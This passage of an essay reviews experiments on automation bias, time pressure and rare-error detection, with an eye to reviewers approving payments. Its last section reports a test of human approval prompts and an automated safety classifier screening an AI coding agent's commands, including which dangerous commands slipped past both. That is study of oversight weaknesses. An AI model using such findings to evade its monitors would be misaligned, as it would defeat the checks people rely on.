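*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians accept wrong advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy equally under both labels. Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% accepted both. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who read X-rays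 less often, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. So reviewers would not necessarily be more critical if a colleague replaced the software, and approving a payment has much the same weakness whether a colleague or an AI prepared it.

### Plenty of time and a course in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the reviewer in the accounts department had under exception routing. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

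Blinded assessors scored the reasoning of the group given some wrong advice at 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, including three in which both groups received the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

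Part of that gap may be due to the loss of good advice. The comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases, so even a physician who spotted and ignored every planted mistake would have had less help than that group. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the benefit of correct advice from the harm of wrong advice. It shows that neither the course nor twelve minutes per case was enough to make up for the bad advice.

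### Learning from results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether reviewers who accept wrong advice at first learn from the outcomes. Physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

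In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever label the AI gave them. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. They rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients, which was too high, and 51 for the others, which was almost exactly right.

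The drug in the second experiment had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated its effectiveness for them at 67.6. For the other patients, the figures were 37% and 47.2.

The physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. To discover that the drug was useless, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the other group they treated about 11 patients and left 19 untreated, which allowed a reasonable comparison, and they still thought the drug worked.

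Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying this to hospitals, where doctors know much more about a patient than a label and an outcome. They also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. But the feedback in the experiment was far better than a payment reviewer gets. If a reviewer approves a transfer to a fraudster, weeks may pass before the real supplier complains, and the complaint may go to somebody else.

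### An AI that stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when an AI performs well at first and then deteriorates. Of the 48 participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students, about 40% were resident physicians and the rest were more experienced. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked.

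The sounds came in four blocks of ten, half of them normal. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. The pictures of the sound waves in the fourth block came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants accepted wrong advice for about 42% of the recordings. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed it getting worse.

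Schlicker and colleagues also tested cognitive forcing. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they listened. The others recorded their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

These first answers also measure how well participants did without help, and their accuracy stayed roughly constant across the four blocks. In the second and third blocks, people with advice did better than the failing AI but worse than people without advice. Oversight therefore succeeded if the goal was to correct some of the AI's mistakes, but failed if the goal was for the person and the AI together to do at least as well as the person would alone. A hospital that compared its doctors only with the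 AI would have concluded that oversight was working.

In the last three blocks, some participants must have replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the AI. Cognitive forcing was therefore not enough, because it gets reviewers to look at the evidence but doesn't stop them from deferring to the AI afterwards. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no less accurate.

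The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's errors from that of the mismatched pictures on the poor results in the last block. The blocks also always came in the same order. But the comparison with unaided answers is stronger than in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, because the same people judged the same recordings before and after seeing the advice.

### Reminders, warnings and traffic lights

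Adding a second person is a common remedy outside the laboratory. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people who flew the simulator alone with two-person crews. The second crew member made no significant difference to omission or commission errors. Telling participants that they must verify every recommendation, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, also made no significant difference. Explaining both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

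This doesn't rule out two-person checks. The second student watched the same screen while doing multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. In separate verification by two people, which the EU AI Act will require for remote biometric identification, each person makes an independent judgement.

The evidence on warnings is inconsistent, even within one paper. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified fictitious tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave the wrong answer for all ten samples with one mixture of cells and the right answer for the other 50.

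The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. Those told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the ten samples, those told that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30% to 17%.

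The third experiment used the same warning with 243 people and added a group without AI. Among people with AI, those who had read the warning got 32% of the samples wrong and those who had not got 35% wrong. The group without AI got 4% wrong. The warning did seem to help after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read it then got 15% wrong, compared with 24% for those who had not. The 15% was not significantly more than the 6% for people who had never had the AI.

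People can know that a machine makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its wrong advice more often than the other students did. The students in the flight simulator even thought their assistant was worse than it was.

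A remedy that points to particular cases has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

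The traffic light, presented in the trial as a behavioural nudge, is really a flagger, and it may miss the same errors as the model it checks. The other models may well recognise an error that a researcher has inserted deliberately but give a green light to one that ChatGPT makes by itself. The physicians also saw the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

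### Rejecting sound advice

A reviewer can also trust a machine too little. In the first block of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 81% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every piece of advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have disregarded good answers, or got worse answers because they asked worse questions.

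People's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A specialist who complains about the software may therefore still approve its mistakes.

The same group of reviewers can accept too much wrong advice and reject too much correct advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendations for 21 written cases. They rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though on average they trusted the wrong ones less.

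In signal detection terms, this is a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16.5%, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. A general warning about AI that only made these reviewers more suspicious would raise both rates. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was actually fair. In their own first experiment, the warning didn't increase errors on samples where the AI was right, but the task only required counting coloured cells, which people can do without help.

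### From the laboratory to the accounts department

Wrong advice was more common in all of these experiments than in the accounts department, where the rate is 2%. It made up 12% of events in the flight simulator, 24% of the mammograms, half of the altered recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and slightly more than half of the cases that Choudhury and colleagues used.

If the nurses and physicians in that last study reviewed the 400 payments with the same two rates, they would stop four of the eight wrong payments but also reject about 65 sound ones. No firm would tolerate that for long. If they rejected only 5% of the sound payments, with the same ability to tell wrong payments from sound ones, they would stop about 25% of the wrong ones. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors in the laboratory could therefore catch only 25% at work without any loss of skill. Frequent errors may also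 keep participants alert, although few of those in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment noticed even a complete breakdown. The tests that plant rare errors in a stream of work examine this directly.

Because the researchers choose the errors, they also influence how many of them people catch. Gaube and colleagues found the largest gaps between good and bad advice on X-rays that human readers are known to find difficult, such as those with disease in parts of the image where doctors often miss it. Real software may make mistakes that are easier or harder to see. This is less of a problem for experiments that include unaided people, because they show how hard the same cases are without advice. In the flight simulator and in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unaided people made errors on only 3% and 4% of the critical cases, so the higher error rates among aided people were due to the machine.

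Most participants also had no independent record to consult. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues had only labels and outcomes, and those in the study by Schlicker and colleagues had only a recording and a few facts about the patient. A payment reviewer who can telephone the supplier may do better. But the students in the flight simulator had perfectly accurate gauges and still followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, so the improvement may be limited.

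Participants in these experiments could not lose money or harm a patient by accepting wrong advice. People might check more carefully when mistakes have such consequences, so the experiments may underestimate real reviewers. But the experiments also left out pressures to approve, such as a supplier on the telephone asking for the money or the prospect of an argument with a colleague. Most participants could also take their time, and only the experiments with short deadlines show how people review advice under time pressure.

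The little evidence on consequences comes from Mosier and colleagues, who found that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. The researchers compared these groups after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Sánchez calls the evidence that reliance on AI harms diagnosis a "signal", because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limitations, and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

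## Experiments on short deadlines and missing information

A short deadline, such as the accounts department's 72 seconds per payment, could harm review in two ways. The reviewer may see less of each file and judge it less accurately, whoever prepared it, or may rely more on the software's green tick. Researchers can separate these effects by running the same task at two speeds, with and without a machine's advice.

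### Bags on a countdown

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants in a simulated luggage check either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable decision aid, and others had an aid with low reliability. In the first experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image. In the second, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made their final decision.

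The shorter time limit made performance worse with or without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came last. Perhaps the late advice made up for what people had missed in a hurried inspection. Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) also recorded how much of each image people looked at. The 45 participants, all novices, saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then could see it only through a small window they moved with the mouse. One group had five seconds per image and the other had ten. Half of the images contained a gun or a knife.

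Participants found 94.3% of the weapons when they had ten seconds and 83.9% when they had five. With five seconds, they also correctly cleared four percentage points fewer of the harmless bags, so they hadn't just become more lenient. Their sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96. They moved the viewing window faster under the shorter limit but still uncovered less of a bag before declaring it safe.

Hurried participants were also worse at finding weapons in unusual places. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people were equally good at finding weapons there and elsewhere, but with five seconds they found 4.8 percentage points fewer of those that were elsewhere. A payment reviewer in a hurry may similarly look first at the amount, where most slips occur, and never reach the account number.

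Part of the fall in the catch rate may come from the experiment's rule that a failure to answer in time counted as "no threat". Some of the missed weapons may have been in bags that participants hadn't finished checking. A firm that releases every payment still in the queue at five o'clock has the same rule. If it held those payments until the next morning, the shortage of time would cause delays instead of missed frauds.

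The aid in this experiment was right 85% of the time but didn't help participants, who were right 86.3% of the time with it and 88.3% without it. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended on it more under the shorter limit. They point out that the earlier experiments that found greater dependence used much tighter limits, and that people here had little reason to trust an aid that was no better than they were.

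These catch rates give the break-even point for exception routing. If routing doubled the time per bag from five seconds to ten, the screener would find more weapons only if the aid flagged more than 89% of them (83.9 ÷ 94.3). The aid flagged 29 of every 30 weapons, which is above that threshold. But it also flagged 8 of every 30 harmless bags, so the screener would still have to inspect 37 bags out of 60 and would have about eight seconds for each instead of ten.

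### When deferring improves the score

Rice and Keller (2009) found that time pressure helped people who were using a highly reliable aid, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013). People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than the aid itself. Those under time pressure tended to follow its advice, and they did as well as the aid or better.

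A deadline does not always improve performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looking for targets in a simulated drone task again depended more on the aid when they were in a hurry. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find and concluded that the deadline helped only with the difficult ones. This is to be expected, because people who can easily see a target gain little by following the aid.

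People who get used to complying with an automated aid under time pressure can keep doing so when they have more time. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), 72 students did two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who worked under time pressure in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had more time to overrule the aid. An accounts department that introduces exception routing after years of 72-second checks may therefore not get the full benefit of the extra time immediately.

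People can also use software more without deferring to it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), participants matched missiles to missions, and the requirements changed towards the end. Under time pressure, they used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

Deferring to an aid can raise a reviewer's accuracy while removing the independent check that review is meant to provide. If the aid is right 95 times out of 100, a reviewer who always follows it scores 95 and catches none of its five errors. A reviewer who catches three of the five but wrongly overrules ten correct answers scores 88. The second reviewer does worse in an experiment that measures accuracy, but is better for any firm in which a missed error costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm.

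So Rice and Keller's result can be encouraging for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible but not for someone who wants a safeguard, because a person who matches the aid's performance by following it adds nothing to it. If only correct answers matter and the software gives more of them than the reviewer does, the firm could use the software alone and save the reviewer's wages.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

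Most of the evidence on professionals under a deadline comes from one experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of the images and clearly wrong on many of the others.

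Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level a certain DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants moved their estimate across 25% to agree with the AI. They corrected their own error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all aided estimates. Of those 38 cases, 19 occurred under the time limit and 19 without it.

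But the errors were larger under the time limit. In the 19 cases with a countdown, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 points in the 19 cases without one. A firm that counted only the number of wrong payments would miss a change like this, because the same number of errors could cost it much more money.

The 7% isn't comparable with the 65% of wrong recommendations that students followed in the flight simulator, because it is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI gave good advice, and it leaves out cases where the expert and the AI were both wrong from the start. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI, since people who judge the same image twice sometimes give one estimate above a cutoff and one below it, and no group did the second round unaided. With only 19 reversals in each condition,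 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the deadline, and Rosbach and colleagues compared the sizes of the errors without a significance test. They add that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of specimens waiting for them, which may affect people differently from a countdown.

Across all 20 images, the AI did more good than harm. It reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. The participants moved closer to the AI's estimates when they were short of time, which helps if the estimate is good.

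Two further papers analyse the same experiment, so they add detail but no independent confirmation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight people gave to the AI's estimate with the weight they gave to their own earlier one. The two were nearly equal. Time pressure increased the AI's weight, but people's own judgement still counted slightly more. Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the expert's own judgement had been wrong. Participants followed the AI more closely when it repeated their error. Under the time limit, they relied on the AI more in general, and whether it repeated their error made less difference.

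### A deadline or a fine

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared the effects of time pressure and financial stakes on 302 people recruited online. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Each participant worked under three payment schemes. One paid 50 cents for a correct answer, another paid the same but deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

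The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. The deadline slightly reduced accuracy, which Haduong and Smith attribute to rushing. People took an average of 20 seconds under the deadline, compared with 30 under the other schemes. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

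The deadline did the most harm when the AI's answer came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Without time pressure, these explanations had made people better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but under the deadline people got significantly worse at both. ChatGPT had written each explanation to support a given answer and could have written an equally fluent one for the opposite answer, so an explanation did not prove that the answer was right.

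Unaided, people correctly tell real hotel reviews from fake ones about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from chance. That probably explains why the extra care that came with the fine helped so little. Careful readers had nothing to check the text against, like the reviewer whose only document is a forged invoice.

### Gaps that people don't notice

A reviewer who knows that a document is missing can ask for it or hold the payment. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice that a list of possible problems is incomplete. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, and a final branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of a hundred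 belonged to each branch.

People who saw the full fault tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. For them, "all other problems" also had to cover the missing branches, so they should have put 47% there to agree with the first group, but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

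The usual explanation is that people don't think of what they can't see. Some participants may instead have interpreted the remaining branches too broadly, for instance by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. Either habit could mislead a payment reviewer. If a screen shows an invoice, an order and a supplier's confirmation but no delivery note, the reviewer may assume the file is complete, or may treat the supplier's confirmation as evidence of delivery.

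A fixed list of required documents, with an empty box beside each missing one, would make such gaps visible, but only for documents that somebody thought to list. Fischhoff and colleagues' participants had no deadline and no proposal to approve, so the experiment can't show how many wrong payments a reviewer would let through because of a gap.

### Evidence only the reviewer has

The AI can also lack information that the reviewer has. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) had people estimate house prices with help from an AI. Some of them also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. Those who saw the photograph used it to adjust the AI's estimate, and they did better than either people or the AI alone.

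In most of the other experiments, people given the machine's advice did worse than the machine would have done alone. In the luggage check, the person and the aid examined the same X-ray, so the person could contribute only a second reading of it. The photograph gave people information that the machine didn't use. A payment reviewer who has the original contract, or who remembers that the supplier moved offices last month, can also add information. The photograph experiment supports giving reviewers records that the payment software doesn't use, although adjusting a price isn't quite the same as deciding whether to stop a payment.

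### What a check costs

Reviewers may not use evidence they could get if checking it is hard work. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI proposed an exit, and participants could trace the path themselves or accept the answer. In five experiments with 731 people, the researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations, and the money at stake. All three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. They conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

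On this view, an explanation reduces errors when it makes the answer easier to check. A line drawn through a hard maze does this because following the line is much easier than finding the way. The ChatGPT explanations of hotel reviews didn't make it easier to find out whether a guest had really stayed at the hotel.

The searches of X-ray images fit this account. Rieger and colleagues' participants had to move a window across the image to see it, so checking each part took effort. When they had an aid, they uncovered less of a bag before declaring it safe. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched simulated medical images for target letters. A highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid searched less of the image when they were in a hurry.

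A firm can therefore help its reviewers by making checks quicker as well as by giving them more time. If the accounts department's screen showed the account number from the contract next to the one on the invoice, the reviewer could compare them in a few seconds without opening a file, even with all 400 payments to get through. The firm would still need exception routing for checks that can't be sped up, such as a call to the supplier.

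### More than the reviewer can use

Supplying missing information doesn't always improve people's judgment. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 psychologists and psychology students a case history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient, each with five options. Their accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, compared with 20% for guessing. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. A longer file could likewise make a payment reviewer more confident in an approval without making the approval more likely to be right.

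Oskamp set no deadline, but Tatasciore and Loft tested extra information under time limits in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Their task closely resembles approving a proposal. Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Some displays were more transparent, meaning that they showed more information about the automation and its advice.

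With the extra information in the more transparent displays, people judged the advice more accurately and trusted the automation more. The shorter time limit made them less accurate, and greater transparency did not remove that loss. Hurried reviewers therefore don't always need less on the screen. Neither experiment added information until performance got worse, so neither shows where overload begins. Whether extra information helps may depend on how relevant it is to the decision. Details about how the automation chose a vehicle bear directly on whether to accept its choice, whereas more pages about a patient's life don't help answer a question about the patient unless they contain the answer.

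### A deadline, a gap and someone else's answer

None of these experiments combines a short deadline, an incomplete file and someone else's proposal to review. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) comes closest. Its 129 participants saw pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and, after the photographs disappeared, decided whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

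The system's answers raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The gain was larger when people viewed for two seconds than for ten, and final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten. The system made up for most of the accuracy lost to shorter viewing, but people would have been much more accurate if they had copied its answer every time.

People did badly as a check on the system. When it was wrong, they were less accurate after seeing its answer than before, because some gave up a correct judgement. Their accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% of its earlier level after two seconds' viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences between the time limits were not significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment was a weak test of whether haste makes people accept more errors. An earlier version with a different face test showed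 the same pattern, but none of the effects were significant, possibly because people found those faces too easy.

Participants were much more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were unsure of their own. When the system was wrong, they switched in 33% of cases where they had been guessing, 15% where they had thought their answer probably right, and 7% where they had been certain. The photographs were gone by then, so participants who doubted an answer could check it only against their memory.

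The experiment is only loosely comparable to payment review. Everyone in it had seen the evidence at some point, whereas a payment reviewer may never have seen the contract. Participants also had unlimited time to answer once the faces had gone. We can therefore only infer how the three conditions combine, which probably depends on why the information is missing.

If a document exists but takes too long to open, the deadline causes the gap. Showing reviewers only exceptions should then help a good deal, because a reviewer with ten minutes instead of one can open every file. If the document doesn't exist, or the reviewer has no access to it, extra time helps only if the reviewer notices the gap and has someone to ask. The fault-tree experiment suggests that many won't notice. A reviewer who misses the gap may not feel the doubt that made Hua and colleagues' participants defer to the machine,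 and could confidently approve the payment after a ten-minute check.

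## Tests that plant rare errors in a stream of work

An accounts department can't calculate its reviewer's catch rate from its own files, because they list the errors the reviewer missed as sound payments. Hospitals have the same difficulty. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed may never return to the clinic, so nobody there learns of the error. Rereading old images only partly solves this problem. According to *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), estimates of the share of breast cancers that radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, partly because a second reader who knows that the patient turned out to have cancer judges the old image differently.

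When a firm plants errors, it knows how many there were to catch. Suppose it slips one forged invoice a day into the 400 payments, and its software blocks the payment if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer has stopped 35 forgeries after 50 days, the catch rate for forgeries of this kind is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81% because the sample is small. Planting ten times as many would give a firmer figure in a week, but errors would then be much more common than in the reviewer's usual work. One forgery a day raises the prevalence only from 2% to 2.2%.

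### People miss more when there is less to find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% of the images contained one, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it occurs even when people can look at each image as long as they like.

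The usual explanation is that people stop looking sooner. Someone who has seen dozens of images without a tool has learned that a quick look is nearly always enough, and answers "no tool" before searching the whole image. People also want stronger evidence before they report something rare, which is the right adjustment under signal detection theory, so false alarms tend to fall as misses rise.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, found strong support for the first part of this explanation. Their 141 students searched for a T among 24 similar shapes, and only 10% of the displays had one. Students who typically searched longer before answering that there was no T did better (correlation 0.79). Those who did well on a short test with a T in half of the displays also tended to do well when it was rare (correlation 0.67). A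 firm might therefore be able to pick good reviewers by testing them for an hour with frequent planted errors instead of for months with rare ones, although nobody has shown this for payments.

Hasty reviewers might not improve if the firm made them slow down. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly. In one, people had to wait before they could answer. In another, an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Neither removed the low-prevalence effect.

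Mind wandering might instead explain some of these failures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to this drifting. If they are right, requiring every payment to stay on the screen for 72 seconds would do little to help a reviewer whose attention has drifted by the three-hundredth invoice.

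### Cancers among a hospital's ordinary cases

The people looking for tools had no training in the task and no responsibility for patients. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists show the same effect in their daily work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work, 50 with cancer and 50 without. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Each case had a fictitious name and medical history, and only a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that it was a test. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

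Nine months after the last of these cases, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

| | In the hospital (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The hospital's radiologists missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of those, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The cancers were therefore visible, and finding them didn't take unusually long, since the laboratory session allowed less than two minutes per case.

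By the formula for d′ given earlier, the radiologists' sensitivity was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the hospital. If they had only adjusted their threshold to the prevalence in the hospital, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers there. Most of the rise in missed cancers from 12% to 30% therefore seems to come from a poorer ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, as one would expect if they searched less thoroughly.

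The radiologists also changed their threshold much less than they should have under the theory. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1% and each error does as much harm as before, a reviewer should require evidence about 99 times as strong before reporting a cancer. The radiologists' rates imply that they required evidence about twice as strong. This smaller change may have been right, because a missed cancer harms a patient in the hospital but not in the laboratory. The estimate is rough because it pools readings from different radiologists and relies on a difference in false alarms that could be due to chance.

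The study's main weakness is that both the prevalence and the setting differed between the laboratory and the hospital. Evans and colleagues considered it impossible to vary only the prevalence, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy mammograms. They argue that radiologists should be more motivated when the patients seem real, so a lack of motivation can't explain why they missed more cancers in the hospital. But interruptions or a heavier workload could. Wolfe later suggested that rarity might cause perhaps half of the errors in screening, an estimate that attributes the whole difference to prevalence.

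The 30% also depends on which cancers the researchers planted. They chose fairly subtle ones, including some on mammograms that an earlier radiologist had read as normal. Similarly, a firm that plants crude forgeries will get a misleadingly high catch rate.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a planted-error test of the approval prompts in Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running programs. Users approve 97% of these prompts, and a planted command can help show whether they would notice a harmful one.

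Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated classifier, which Anthropic now offers in place of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

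The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers stopped only six of those, so 110 got past both. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This looks like the shared blind spot described earlier, although six cases are too few to be sure. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, a small gain for a review that took 1,053 people.

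Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Turan's simulated reviewer also gets worse over a long session, but even when exhausted it stops 20% of dangerous actions, more than these testers did early in a session.

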